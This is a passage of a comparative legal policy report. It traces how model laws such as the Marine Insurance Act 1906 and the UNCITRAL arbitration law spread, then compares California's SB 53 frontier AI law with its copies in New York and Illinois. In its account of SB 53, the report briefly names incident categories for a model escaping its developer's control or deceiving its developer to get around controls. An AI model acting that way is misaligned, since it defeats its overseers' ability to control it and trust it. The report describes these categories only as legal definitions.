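| 1906 text | Nothing, but premium returned | Nothing, but premium returned |
| Insurance Act 2015 | £625,000 | £625,000 |
| Australian proposal | About £994,000 | Nothing |

Australia's proposal therefore used a different test from the British reform, not just a more generous one. Under the proposal, the outcome would have depended on whether the undisclosed fact had anything to do with the loss, whereas in Britain it depends on what the insurer would have charged. A country repairing its copy had at least two reasonable designs to choose from, so two countries working independently could easily have ended up with laws further apart than before.

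Even the £625,000 is open to argument. Davey thinks a court should use the premium the parties would have agreed after a full exchange of information, while the barrister Peter MacDonald Eggers thinks it should use the premium the insurer would have wanted. If the owner could have bargained the insurer down from £16,000 to £14,000, the claim would be worth about £714,000 on Davey's approach. English courts have not yet settled this.

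### Reformed and unreformed versions

Davey divides the law derived from the 1906 Act into a reformed version, which has been English law since 2016, and an unreformed version, which many of the countries that copied the Act still have. Singapore is the clearest example of the unreformed version. In February 2020 a committee of the Singapore Academy of Law recommended copying Britain again, with a single Insurance Contract Act based on the British statutes of 2012 and 2015 and some Australian additions. The committee had also looked at Germany's insurance code of 2008, which also has graded remedies, but thought that adopting it might be "too much of a leap". It preferred British law because it was in English and Singapore's courts could keep using English precedents. Most of the insurers that responded to the committee's consultation agreed with abolishing "basis of the contract" clauses,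 but in 2025 Davey found no indication that anyone would act on the report.

Some businesses have adopted Britain's changes by contract without waiting for their own legislature. In a case before Singapore's international commercial court in 2022, Singapore law governed the policy, but the parties had written into it the Marine Insurance Act 1906 "as amended by the Insurance Act 2015". By contrast, protection and indemnity clubs, in which shipowners insure one another against liability, routinely exclude the 2015 Act when they use English law. Their managers already have wide discretion to pay doubtful claims, so the clubs may have had little need for the Act. Elsewhere in the marine market, Davey sees no general move to avoid the new rules. He attributes English law's recent loss of market share to the movement of capital within China, not to the reform.

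New Zealand's Insurance Law Reform Act 1977 changed the remedies for misstatements and breaches of warranty, including in marine insurance, 38 years before Britain changed the original. In Canada, much of the change came through the courts, which by 2001 had departed substantially from the British view of warranties, including on whether an owner could put a breach right before a loss. At that time, the Australian Law Reform Commission still listed Hong Kong among the places that followed the British Act, but it also listed New Zealand and Canada, so a place could be on the list even if its law differed a good deal from Britain's.

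### Who pays for amending first?

Australian officials and insurers described a problem that can arise whenever people value a text because others use it too. Suppose every country with a copy of the Act would prefer a better rule on disclosure. The first to adopt one faces difficulties that later adopters mostly avoid. Its insurers have to explain the new law to reinsurers, its lawyers can rely less on English cases, and foreign customers may take their business elsewhere until they know how the courts will interpret the change. Each country therefore has a reason to wait, and the old rule can survive even though they would all prefer a better one.

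For similar reasons, the Australian judge Michael Kirby wrote in 1995 that the lead on reform would have to come from the countries that write the most marine insurance. Britain had no foreign text to keep in line with, but it had hesitated too. In 1980 the Law Commission left marine insurance out of its proposals for reforming insurance law because it thought the law was working satisfactorily and did not want to disturb the certainty that helped London compete for international business.

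Legislatures may simply have had more pressing things to do. Calls for reform in Britain began in 1957, but the Law Commissions did not start the review that led to the 2015 Act until 2006. Industry lobbying accounts for some of the delay. St John's Chambers' *Insurance Act 2015* (2018) quotes the Law Commission as saying that insurers did not try to justify the principles of the 1906 Act but argued for "market-based solutions" instead of legislation. *Trade Voice*, an article by Hertzell, then the law commissioner for commercial law, names a 2002 report by the British Insurance Law Association as a major reason for the review. A later British bill on insurable interest stalled because of what the Singapore Academy of Law calls "other priorities".

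Australia in 1984 offers the best test, because its parliament rewrote the law for most insurance policies but left marine insurance alone. A crowded timetable therefore cannot explain the omission. The stated reason was international trade, which fits the idea that the disadvantages of having a different law from other countries delayed reform. The memorandum of 1997 also fits this idea. New Zealand's Act of 1977 shows that these disadvantages did not make reform impossible, at least for a small country willing to accept them.

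After 2015, uniformity became a reason for Australia and Singapore to amend their Acts, since doing so would have brought their law back into line with English law, and they would no longer have been first. Both could reasonably have waited a few years to see how English judges interpreted the new provisions, which the courts had hardly considered when the Singapore committee reported, but that reason weakens every year. Singapore has also kept the old rules for consumer and non-marine business insurance, where consistency with the international shipping market matters much less. The drawbacks of amending first seem to have held reform back until Britain acted. Since then, both countries have probably neglected it because they had other priorities.

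States that share an AI law could face both problems. A developer that has built one compliance process for several states will object when the first state changes its text, even if the change is sensible. Once one state has made the change, the other legislatures don't have to take it up. Marine insurers could tolerate a delay of decades because they could draft policy terms to avoid the Act's outdated rules, but an AI developer has to comply with an outdated duty until the legislature changes it.

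### How courts changed the law without changing the words

Judges also changed how the 1906 Act worked. As the previous section described, the House of Lords added the requirement in 1994 that a non-disclosure must have induced the insurer to agree. The Supreme Court of Victoria adopted this requirement for Australia three years later, although the Australian parliament had not amended its own Act.

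English judges have since refined the idea. In a 2003 case, a driver had failed to tell a motor insurer about a conviction. The conviction would have raised the premium only because the insurer's file wrongly recorded an earlier accident as the driver's fault. If the driver had disclosed the conviction, the insurer would have quoted a higher premium, the driver would have objected, and the mistake would have come to light. The insurer would then have charged the ordinary premium, so the non-disclosure had made no difference. Ten years later the High Court applied the same reasoning to the ship *Nancy*. Her owners had not disclosed that port inspectors had detained her over safety deficiencies, but they could have shown that the deficiencies had since been fixed.

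Not every reinterpretation has helped policyholders. In 2021 a judge held that facts about a company director could be material even if they did not suggest personal dishonesty. Malaysian prosecutors had charged the director, a former head of Goldman Sachs's international business, under financial services law before dropping the case. Davey thinks the decision stretched materiality too far. He expects such decisions to influence other countries that use the 1906 text, including Singapore, because they concern words that the reformed and unreformed versions still share.

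Davey concludes that judges have changed the duty of disclosure at least as much as Parliament has. They have had far less freedom to change the remedy. One appeal judge called avoidance "a drastic remedy" and wanted to limit it to plain cases when the non-disclosure was honest. A judge who dislikes the result can decide that a fact was immaterial, that the insurer waived disclosure, or that the insurer would have agreed to the same terms anyway. The last finding is unavailable in the worked claim, because the insurer would have charged £6,000 more. If the other two are also unavailable, a court applying the 1906 text has to let the insurer pay nothing, because it has no power under that text to award £625,000.

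## How have other model laws fared?

Australia and Singapore still have marine insurance rules that Britain abandoned in 2015. Other widely copied texts, some of which experts drafted to be copied, help show whether it is unusual for a statute to spread widely and for the copies to fall out of date.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law on arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute choose a private tribunal to decide it instead of a court. They still rely on national law, because a court may have to enforce the tribunal's decision, called an award, or set it aside. UNCITRAL's 1985 Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration gives legislatures a ready-made statute.

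UNCITRAL's table shows that 127 jurisdictions in 93 states had laws "based on or influenced by" the Model Law by May 2026. The number is still growing. Drahozal (2017), in *Diversity and Uniformity in International Arbitration Law*, put it at just over 100 jurisdictions in 72 countries. The 1906 Act spread mainly among places that had been under British rule, whereas the Model Law has reached Germany, Japan, Russia, Iran and Mexico. It spread even though some leading arbitration centres did not set an example. UNCITRAL lists Scotland but not England, France or Switzerland, although businesses often arbitrate in London, Paris and Geneva.

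The figure of 127 is an upper limit on the number of faithful copies. UNCITRAL notes that states may depart from the text and advises readers to check each law for deviations. The drafters wanted the "highest possible uniformity" (quoted by Drahozal), but scholars still complain that countries differ on which disputes may go to arbitration and whether proceedings are confidential.

Courts can also introduce differences. Lewis (2015), in *Testing the harmonisation and uniformity of the UNCITRAL model law*, examined how far Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore had achieved uniformity on Article 34, which lets courts set aside an arbitral award. Judges' attitudes changed at different times. Hong Kong's judges took the most international approach before 1995, while Singapore's moved strongly in that direction only after 2004.

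UNCITRAL amended the Model Law in 2006. According to the Encyclopedia of Private International Law, the main changes were a more modern rule on the form of an arbitration agreement and fuller rules on interim measures, which are temporary orders such as a freeze on a party's assets. Ten years later, only 25 states had based their legislation on the new version. In UNCITRAL's table for May 2026, 50 of the 127 entries, or 39%, are marked as based on the 2006 text.

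The difference depends mostly on when a legislature acted. Of the 63 entries dated 2007 or later, 49 have the new text. Of the 64 earlier entries, only Ontario has it, in a revised law that the table still lists under 1987. UNCITRAL marks only 13 of the 50 entries with the new text as revisions of an earlier law based on the Model Law, though the true number may be higher because the table depends on what governments report. New adopters therefore usually took the current version, while most existing adopters kept the old one.

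Australia and Canada responded very differently to the 2006 amendments. All nine Australian legislatures in the table, including the federal parliament, enacted the amended text between 2010 and 2017. Canada had been much quicker to adopt the original, and ten of its fourteen entries date from 1986, a year after UNCITRAL finished the text. But only British Columbia and Ontario have adopted the amended version, and the other twelve Canadian laws all date from before 2000.

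Kozuka (2007), in *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law*, argues that a country may adopt a uniform law because it is better than the existing law or because having the same law as other countries is useful. A country with an outdated arbitration statute could gain both benefits by enacting the Model Law. A country that already had the 1985 text stood to gain less from the amendments, because it already had most of the improvement and foreign businesses knew its law.

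### American uniform acts

Since the 1890s, the Uniform Law Commission has drafted laws for American states to enact. According to the Wisconsin Policy Project, its commissioners prepare a text, debate it much as a legislature would and vote on it. Each state then decides whether to enact it. The commission's greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which it wrote with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Code covers subjects such as sales of goods and secured loans, and almost every American jurisdiction has adopted it. Drahozal counted 167 uniform or model laws on the commission's website, many of which have been far less widely adopted.

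The Uniform Sales Act was largely an American version of Chalmers's sale of goods code. Smythe reports in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States* that 34 states adopted it between 1906 and 1947. American legislatures were therefore willing to copy Chalmers when offered a suitable text, but about 30% of the states had still not done so after four decades.

The commission has also found it hard to get states to adopt revisions. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia adopted its 1955 arbitration act, but only 18 states and the District had adopted the 2000 revision by 2017, according to Drahozal. The Commercial Code is an important exception. Its drafters approved a rewritten article on secured loans in 1998, and every state had enacted it by the end of 2001.

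Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, studied why states adopted some of the commission's acts but not others. They weighed the advantages and drawbacks of uniformity for the acts, then compared the results with what the states had done. States tended to adopt the acts where uniformity was worthwhile. But the commission had also proposed many acts where it was not, and had enough influence to get some of them adopted. These findings depend on Ribstein and Kobayashi's judgement of where uniformity is worthwhile, which is open to dispute. If the findings are right, wide adoption is only moderate evidence that a uniform law was a good idea.

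The commission's software law is probably its closest parallel to AI. In the 1990s, the commission and the American Law Institute worked on a new article of the Commercial Code for software licences, because the existing rules on sales of goods fitted software poorly. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) reports that academics, consumer groups and industry groups criticised the drafts from the beginning. The Institute eventually withdrew, and the commission issued the text alone as the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. The commission's record with the Commercial Code could not make up for disagreement among the people the new law would affect.

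### The Model Marine Insurance Act of 1922

There is no clear evidence that any state enacted all of Congress's model act, but at least one of its ideas on taxing insurers seems to have spread.

According to the D.C. Council's code, the Act included a tax on underwriting profit, roughly what an insurer has left from its premiums after paying claims and expenses. Washington State passed a similar tax in 1929. According to the text published by the Washington State Legislature, the state taxes only its share of an insurer's national profit from marine business, in proportion to the premiums written there. An insurer with a national profit of $10 million and 5% of its premiums in Washington would owe tax on $500,000.

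The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Tax on underwriting profits of wet marine and transportation insurers* has the same formula in almost identical words. The two states evidently used a common source, which may have been the 1922 Act, but one could also have copied the other, or both could have copied an industry draft.

American law on marine insurance contracts is still divided a century after the model act. Marine News (2022) reported that a federal appeals court had criticised the *Wilburn* decision for undermining uniformity. The magazine suggested a federal statute as one solution.

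### Does a borrowed law work as well as a home-grown one?

A legislature can enact a foreign law that its courts and citizens then ignore. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard looked for this problem in 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001). They classified ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, as "origins" that had developed their formal law largely on their own. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century.

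Eleven of these 39 countries counted as "receptive", meaning they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or their people already knew its basic principles. Japan's drafters, for example, considered both French and German models and left room for local custom. Australia had adapted little, but its British settlers knew English law. The other 28 were "unreceptive".

Berkowitz and colleagues used an index they called "legality" to measure how well each legal system worked. It combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, of court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk of broken contracts. Scores ranged from 8.5 to 21.9. The regression controlled for each country's legal family and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

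Unreceptive countries scored about 3.0 points lower than the others, or 70% of a standard deviation. Receptive countries and origin countries did not differ measurably. Countries with French-derived law scored about 2.1 points lower than those with English law. Among countries with English law, the regression predicts a score of 21.0 for a receptive OECD member and 13.7 for an unreceptive non-member. More than half of that gap comes from OECD membership.

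Countries with lower legality tended to have lower incomes. Berkowitz and colleagues estimated that Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had adopted its law in a receptive way. The negative effect of unreceptive adoption on legality remained when they reclassified doubtful cases such as Mexico and Spain, and when they used different ratings from 1997 and 1998.

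The main objection is that receptiveness is hard to separate from wealth and colonial history. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, people knew English law because settlers had taken over the country, and those settlers also brought capital and political institutions. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, in *The Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*, defend the rival view that a country's legal family is itself closely related to its rules and economic results.

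The study also concerns whole legal systems, so it is only indirect evidence about a single statute. Among the countries that copied the Marine Insurance Act, Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive, while India, Malaysia, Nigeria, Hong Kong and Singapore count as unreceptive. Yet Chen's figures indicate that Singapore's judges routinely handle English insurance cases. A specialised statute used by professionals with their own lawyers may avoid the problems that Berkowitz and colleagues describe. A safety law that relies on a new public regulator is more exposed to them.

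### Watson, Legrand and the Chinese case

Legal scholars also disagree about whether a copied rule is still the same rule. Alan Watson argued in 1974 that transplanting legal rules is socially easy. He said that lawyers and legislators often borrow a foreign rule because they admire the system it comes from, and that the rule can work in a very different society. Pierre Legrand replied in 1997 that legal transplants are impossible. He argued that a rule includes the meaning lawyers give its words, and that this meaning depends on their culture, so a country that copies the rule imports only the words.

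China is a useful test because mainland courts did not inherit the common law. Wang traced the history of China's marine insurance law through archived drafts and interviews with twelve people, including drafters, an insurer, scholars and judges.

Work on the law began in 1951 under the Ministry of Transport, whose 1963 draft closely resembled the Soviet maritime code of 1929. The ministry saw Soviet law as a way to import international shipping practice without adopting the laws of capitalist countries. The Cultural Revolution interrupted the project. When it resumed in 1981, the People's Insurance Company of China, the state insurer and industry regulator, took on the marine insurance chapter. The company had close links with London and considered English law the international standard, partly because London insurers reinsured large risks. It borrowed from both the 1906 Act and the London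 market's standard clauses.

Government lawyers then revised the company's text, adding provisions they thought any statute on a type of contract should contain and dropping the rule on insurable interest after foreign experts advised against it. Academics who joined the drafting in 1991 thought the chapter favoured insurers too much, but they could not force the company to change it.

Admiration for English law mattered, as Watson says, but the drafters had first turned to Soviet law, for political reasons, and moved to English law when trade with the West grew. They also changed what they borrowed. *China's revised maritime law* (Shang, 2026) explains that the law that took effect in 1993 required full disclosure, much as English law did. But if an owner innocently left something out, the insurer could end the contract or charge more, and it remained liable for losses that had already happened.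 In the earlier example of the £1,000,000 ship that sank for an unrelated reason, the owner would have received nothing under the 1906 text but probably the full amount under the Chinese law.

The behaviour of Chinese judges fits Legrand's theory better. A judge of the Supreme People's Court told Wang that Chinese courts would develop an approach suited to Chinese conditions rather than copy English methods of interpretation. The judge also said that most policyholders were small businesses with almost no bargaining power. Judges tended to protect policyholders and also drew on their training in civil law, under which a policyholder need only answer the insurer's questions. Wang interviewed only five judges, so it is hard to know how common these attitudes are.

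Culture may not be the main cause of the difference, though. Many American states shared the common law with England but also moved away from its strict rules. In both countries, the reason seems to have been that small policyholders had little bargaining power.

China began to revise the law in 2018 and again borrowed from Britain, despite its judges' different approach. The scholars who drafted the new marine insurance chapter had learned the subject largely from English books, and Wang found many rules from Britain's Insurance Act 2015 in their draft. The legislature passed the revised law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026.

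China's new rule on warranties resembles the British one. After a breach, the insurer isn't liable for later losses unless the breach had no effect on them or the policyholder had already fixed it. In Shang's example, a policy requires a fully enclosed container, but the shipper uses an open-top one. The insurer may still have to pay if a road accident damages the goods, but probably not if rain makes them rust. China had never enacted the 1906 Act, yet it adopted part of Britain's reform before Australia or Singapore did.

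### When has copying worked?

The best-supported condition for a model law's success is that people in different places do business with one another and save money when the law is the same. Marine insurance, arbitration and commercial sales all meet this condition, and Ribstein and Kobayashi found the same tendency across the American uniform acts.

Letting parties contract out of much of the text also seems to help. The 1906 Act and the Model Law both consist largely of default rules. But the software act that only two states enacted did too, so default rules are not enough by themselves.

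The study of 49 countries suggests that borrowed law works better when local people already know it or when legislators adapt it to local conditions. The evidence that adaptation helps a single commercial statute comes mainly from China. However, each adaptation also makes the law less uniform across jurisdictions.

Two other conditions have much weaker support. The 1906 Act is the only clear success here that mainly restated settled law, although the failure of the software act is consistent with the idea that settled practice matters. The only evidence that a dominant market behind the text helps comes from London's marine insurance market, since China borrowed from the same source and the Model Law spread without a dominant market.

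Jurisdictions that have adopted a model law have seldom adopted later revisions of it. The two clear exceptions each occurred within a single federation, when Australia adopted the 2006 arbitration text and when the American states adopted the new rules on secured loans.

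## How far have American states copied one frontier AI law?

Three American states have frontier AI laws with largely the same text, although no uniform-law commission drafted it. The text comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) reports that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. In his signing statement, Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York largely adopted the text within six months, and Illinois within ten.

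### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large one. Illinois later used the same thresholds. *SB 53* covers a company as soon as it begins training such a model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

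The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, because no single incident caused the loss. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

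A large frontier developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its model weights. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.
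- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- It must give its safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a short report with each new model. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

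Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

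Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

### Is SB 53 a codification?

SB 53 partly put into law what the leading companies already did. The legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting enough.

The resemblance to codification is limited. Chalmers recorded the content of the rules, so a shipowner could read in the 1906 Act what would happen after a breach of warranty. SB 53 leaves the content of a framework largely to each company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A comparable marine insurance statute would have required every insurer to publish its policy wording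 and keep to it.

SB 53 also changed the law, which a codifying act aims not to do. The attorney general can now sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so promises that began as voluntary now have legal force. The developer can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 gives the state no power to reject the changes. Because a detailed framework creates more possible violations than a vague one, the law may also encourage developers to promise less.

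Supporters of this design argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they choose their own methods and disclose the results, and government bodies check the disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and expect California to strengthen it. If they are right, other states have been copying a law designed to collect the information needed to write a better one.

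### How New York came to adopt California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 more than three months later, so New York's law did not begin as a copy of California's. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act.

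Their bill was stricter than California's in several ways. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and they could not have released a model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. The attorney general could also have read each company's unredacted safety plan.

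In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of New York's RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, with minimal changes. Lapowsky reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two anonymous sources who had seen the edits. Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill, so the legislature had little time to bargain.

The sources mainly complained that New York would be importing a weaker law. One said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now "suddenly become the ceiling". Lapowsky's comparison supports much of this complaint. The maximum fine would fall from $10 million for a first violation, and $30 million for later ones, to $1 million. New York would lose its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, as well as a provision on distillation, in which a company uses a large model to train a smaller one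 with similar abilities. The sponsors had included that provision partly to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

The change in who counted as a large developer may have mattered as much. The RAISE Act had covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whereas SB 53 sets its threshold by revenue. Revenue is easier to verify but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could build a very capable model and still escape most of California's duties.

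Lapowsky also reported that the new text would require companies to disclose incidents only after harm had occurred, whereas the RAISE Act required a report once there was "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. That slightly overstates the difference, because only three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, even if nobody has been harmed.

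The argument for alignment was mainly about compliance. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that bringing the law closer to California's may make it easier for large developers to operate in several states. Politically, matching laws could also help states answer the complaint that they were creating a patchwork. That same week, President Trump had promised an executive order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI, and some people were proposing SB 53 as a national standard.

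Hochul's reasons are uncertain, since her spokesperson declined to discuss the details. One source suspected that she feared a political fund backed by technology investors, which had just attacked Bores in an advertisement. The spokesperson replied that donations had no influence on government decisions. New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had reportedly preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, which suggests that Hochul was not simply doing what the local industry had asked.

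### Does a second copy add anything?

Lapowsky raised a different objection, that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant. The law already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which New Yorkers can read too, whereas copying another state's privacy law gives residents new rights. New York would mainly gain the power for its own attorney general to punish violations.

That gain has some value, because an attorney general in one state may lack the staff or the will to sue a company, and New York's copy would survive if California repealed the original. But the objection reveals a large difference from marine insurance. A New Zealand court could not decide a claim under New Zealand law by applying a British statute that did not extend there, so New Zealand's copy was needed even though it added nothing new. It was useful because it was the same as Britain's. A state that copies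 SB 53 exactly gains much less, so its legislators have a reason to add something of their own.

New York's legislators negotiated several additions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the compromise. The 72-hour deadline returned, and a new state office would oversee the law. A framework would have to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" risks, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on computing costs did not return.

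Governor Hochul signed the legislature's original bill on the understanding that a rewritten version would replace it in 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the earlier provisions and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It also repeats the California legislature's finding about "an industry best practice", changing "reporting" to "information".

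Hochul agreed to this thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, when no developer had filed a report under it. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. New Zealand copied the 1906 Act nearly as fast, but English courts had already applied the Act's rules for generations.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois began with a very close copy of California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill from February, even included California's plan for a public computing cluster, changing its name from CalCompute to ILCompute. Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July. The Senate-passed text of that bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not include the cluster.

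The major addition is an annual audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor with experience of frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

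The most useful part of the Illinois audit may be the auditor's access to unredacted documents, which allows the auditor to check whether the redacted passages support the published claims. California and New York also allow developers to redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but neither state's law expressly entitles officials to see the redacted text.

However, the auditor reports on whether the developer has met the law's requirements for frameworks and disclosures. One requirement is that the developer follow its own framework, so the auditor can discover that it skipped a test it had promised to run. The auditor may say that a promised test is too easy, but a developer that runs it has still complied. The audit therefore helps enforce developers' promises without making them more demanding.

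California has since taken smaller steps in the same direction. Moses describes one new law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory outside verification, so California may still borrow from Illinois.

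CSIS lists two similar bills alongside the three laws, Michigan's House Bill 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill. The Michigan bill came from a Republican, Sarah Lightner, and already included outside audits when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, a year before Illinois acted. Neither bill appears to have passed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compared the states with frontier AI laws in October, covered only California, New York and Illinois.

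### What the three states have in common

The table is based on the three statutes. The Illinois entries on whistleblowers and rulemaking come from the Senate's version of the bill. Latham & Watkins confirms the penalties and the start dates.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
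| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Rulemaking power | Limited to recognising federal incident-reporting rules | Broad, including new reporting duties | No general power |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
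| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |

Beyond the shared thresholds, all three statutes list the same ten framework topics in the same order, the same seven items for a basic model report, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. They match about as closely as the Australian and New Zealand copies matched the core commercial provisions of the 1906 Act.

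As in marine insurance, some of the differences are local adjustments. Illinois takes its definition of artificial intelligence from an earlier Illinois statute, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges. Illinois also slightly changed the definition of "deploy". In Illinois, giving outsiders a model mainly for "researching" it does not count as deploying it, whereas California and New York make that exception only for developing or evaluating the model. A company that shared a model for research other than development or evaluation might therefore have to publish a report in California and New York but not in Illinois.

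New York and Illinois also copied a weakness in California's penalty clause, which applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, but none of the three Acts sets a fine for failing to do so. California's legislators may have wanted to be lenient with smaller companies, but the gap also covers the well-funded start-ups that the original RAISE Act would have treated as large developers.

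The states differed most on enforcement. Developers report to an emergency services office in California, to a new office of the financial regulator in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, name their major owners and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York left out California's whistleblower rules. The Illinois Senate's version kept most of them but dropped the clauses on legal fees and the burden of proof, which help an employee who sues.

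The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set", in which California covers transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds the audit. That description fits Illinois reasonably well, since its legislators could consult both earlier laws, but it fits New York less well. The RAISE Act was an independent bill until Hochul tried to replace it, and the oversight office came out of a negotiation in which legislators tried to recover some of what they had lost.

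### Do the differences cost developers much?

Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine describes one "core regulatory template". "Template" is the better description for a company that must comply with all three laws, because their requirements are cumulative and don't conflict. A developer can write one framework with the detail that New York requires and use it in every state.

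New York and Illinois require a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, while California allows 15 days. The company can send all three states the same report within 72 hours and correct it later, since all three accept amended reports. The shorter deadline means that engineers must write to regulators while they are still investigating, but a second state with the same deadline adds little work.

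Registration, fees and separate filings are minor costs for a business with over $500 million in revenue. The audit will probably cost more, because outside experts need time with sensitive documents and help from the company's safety staff. But that cost comes from a new duty in one state and would be much the same without the other two laws.

Fines from different states also add up. If a large developer failed to publish a required model report in 2028, the three attorneys general could each seek up to $1 million, or $3 million in total. For a later violation, the limits would be $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states, for a total of $7 million. That is at most 1.4% of a large developer's annual revenue. The original RAISE Act would have allowed a fine of $30 million for the later violation in New York alone.

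Costs could rise if officials interpret the shared text differently. New York's new office may write rules that require additional reports, and the other states would not have to do the same. The three attorneys general could also disagree about whether a company has kept a promise in its framework, much as British, Australian and Singaporean judges can interpret identical sections of the 1906 Act differently. They have had little chance to disagree, because as of December 2026 only California's law is in force.

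## Could one AI safety text serve countries with different legal systems?

California, New York and Illinois share a legal tradition and a federal constitution, and their legislators heard from many of the same companies and campaign groups. Legislators abroad who wanted the same text would have fewer of these advantages.

Different legal traditions need not rule out a common text. The EU AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, including Ireland, a common-law country, and France, which has a civil code. But the EU's institutions enacted it for every member at once, without national parliaments having to copy it, and put the European Commission in charge of the rules on advanced models. Countries outside the EU have no shared legislature or enforcer and have chosen quite different rules.

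### The EU's Act and its Code

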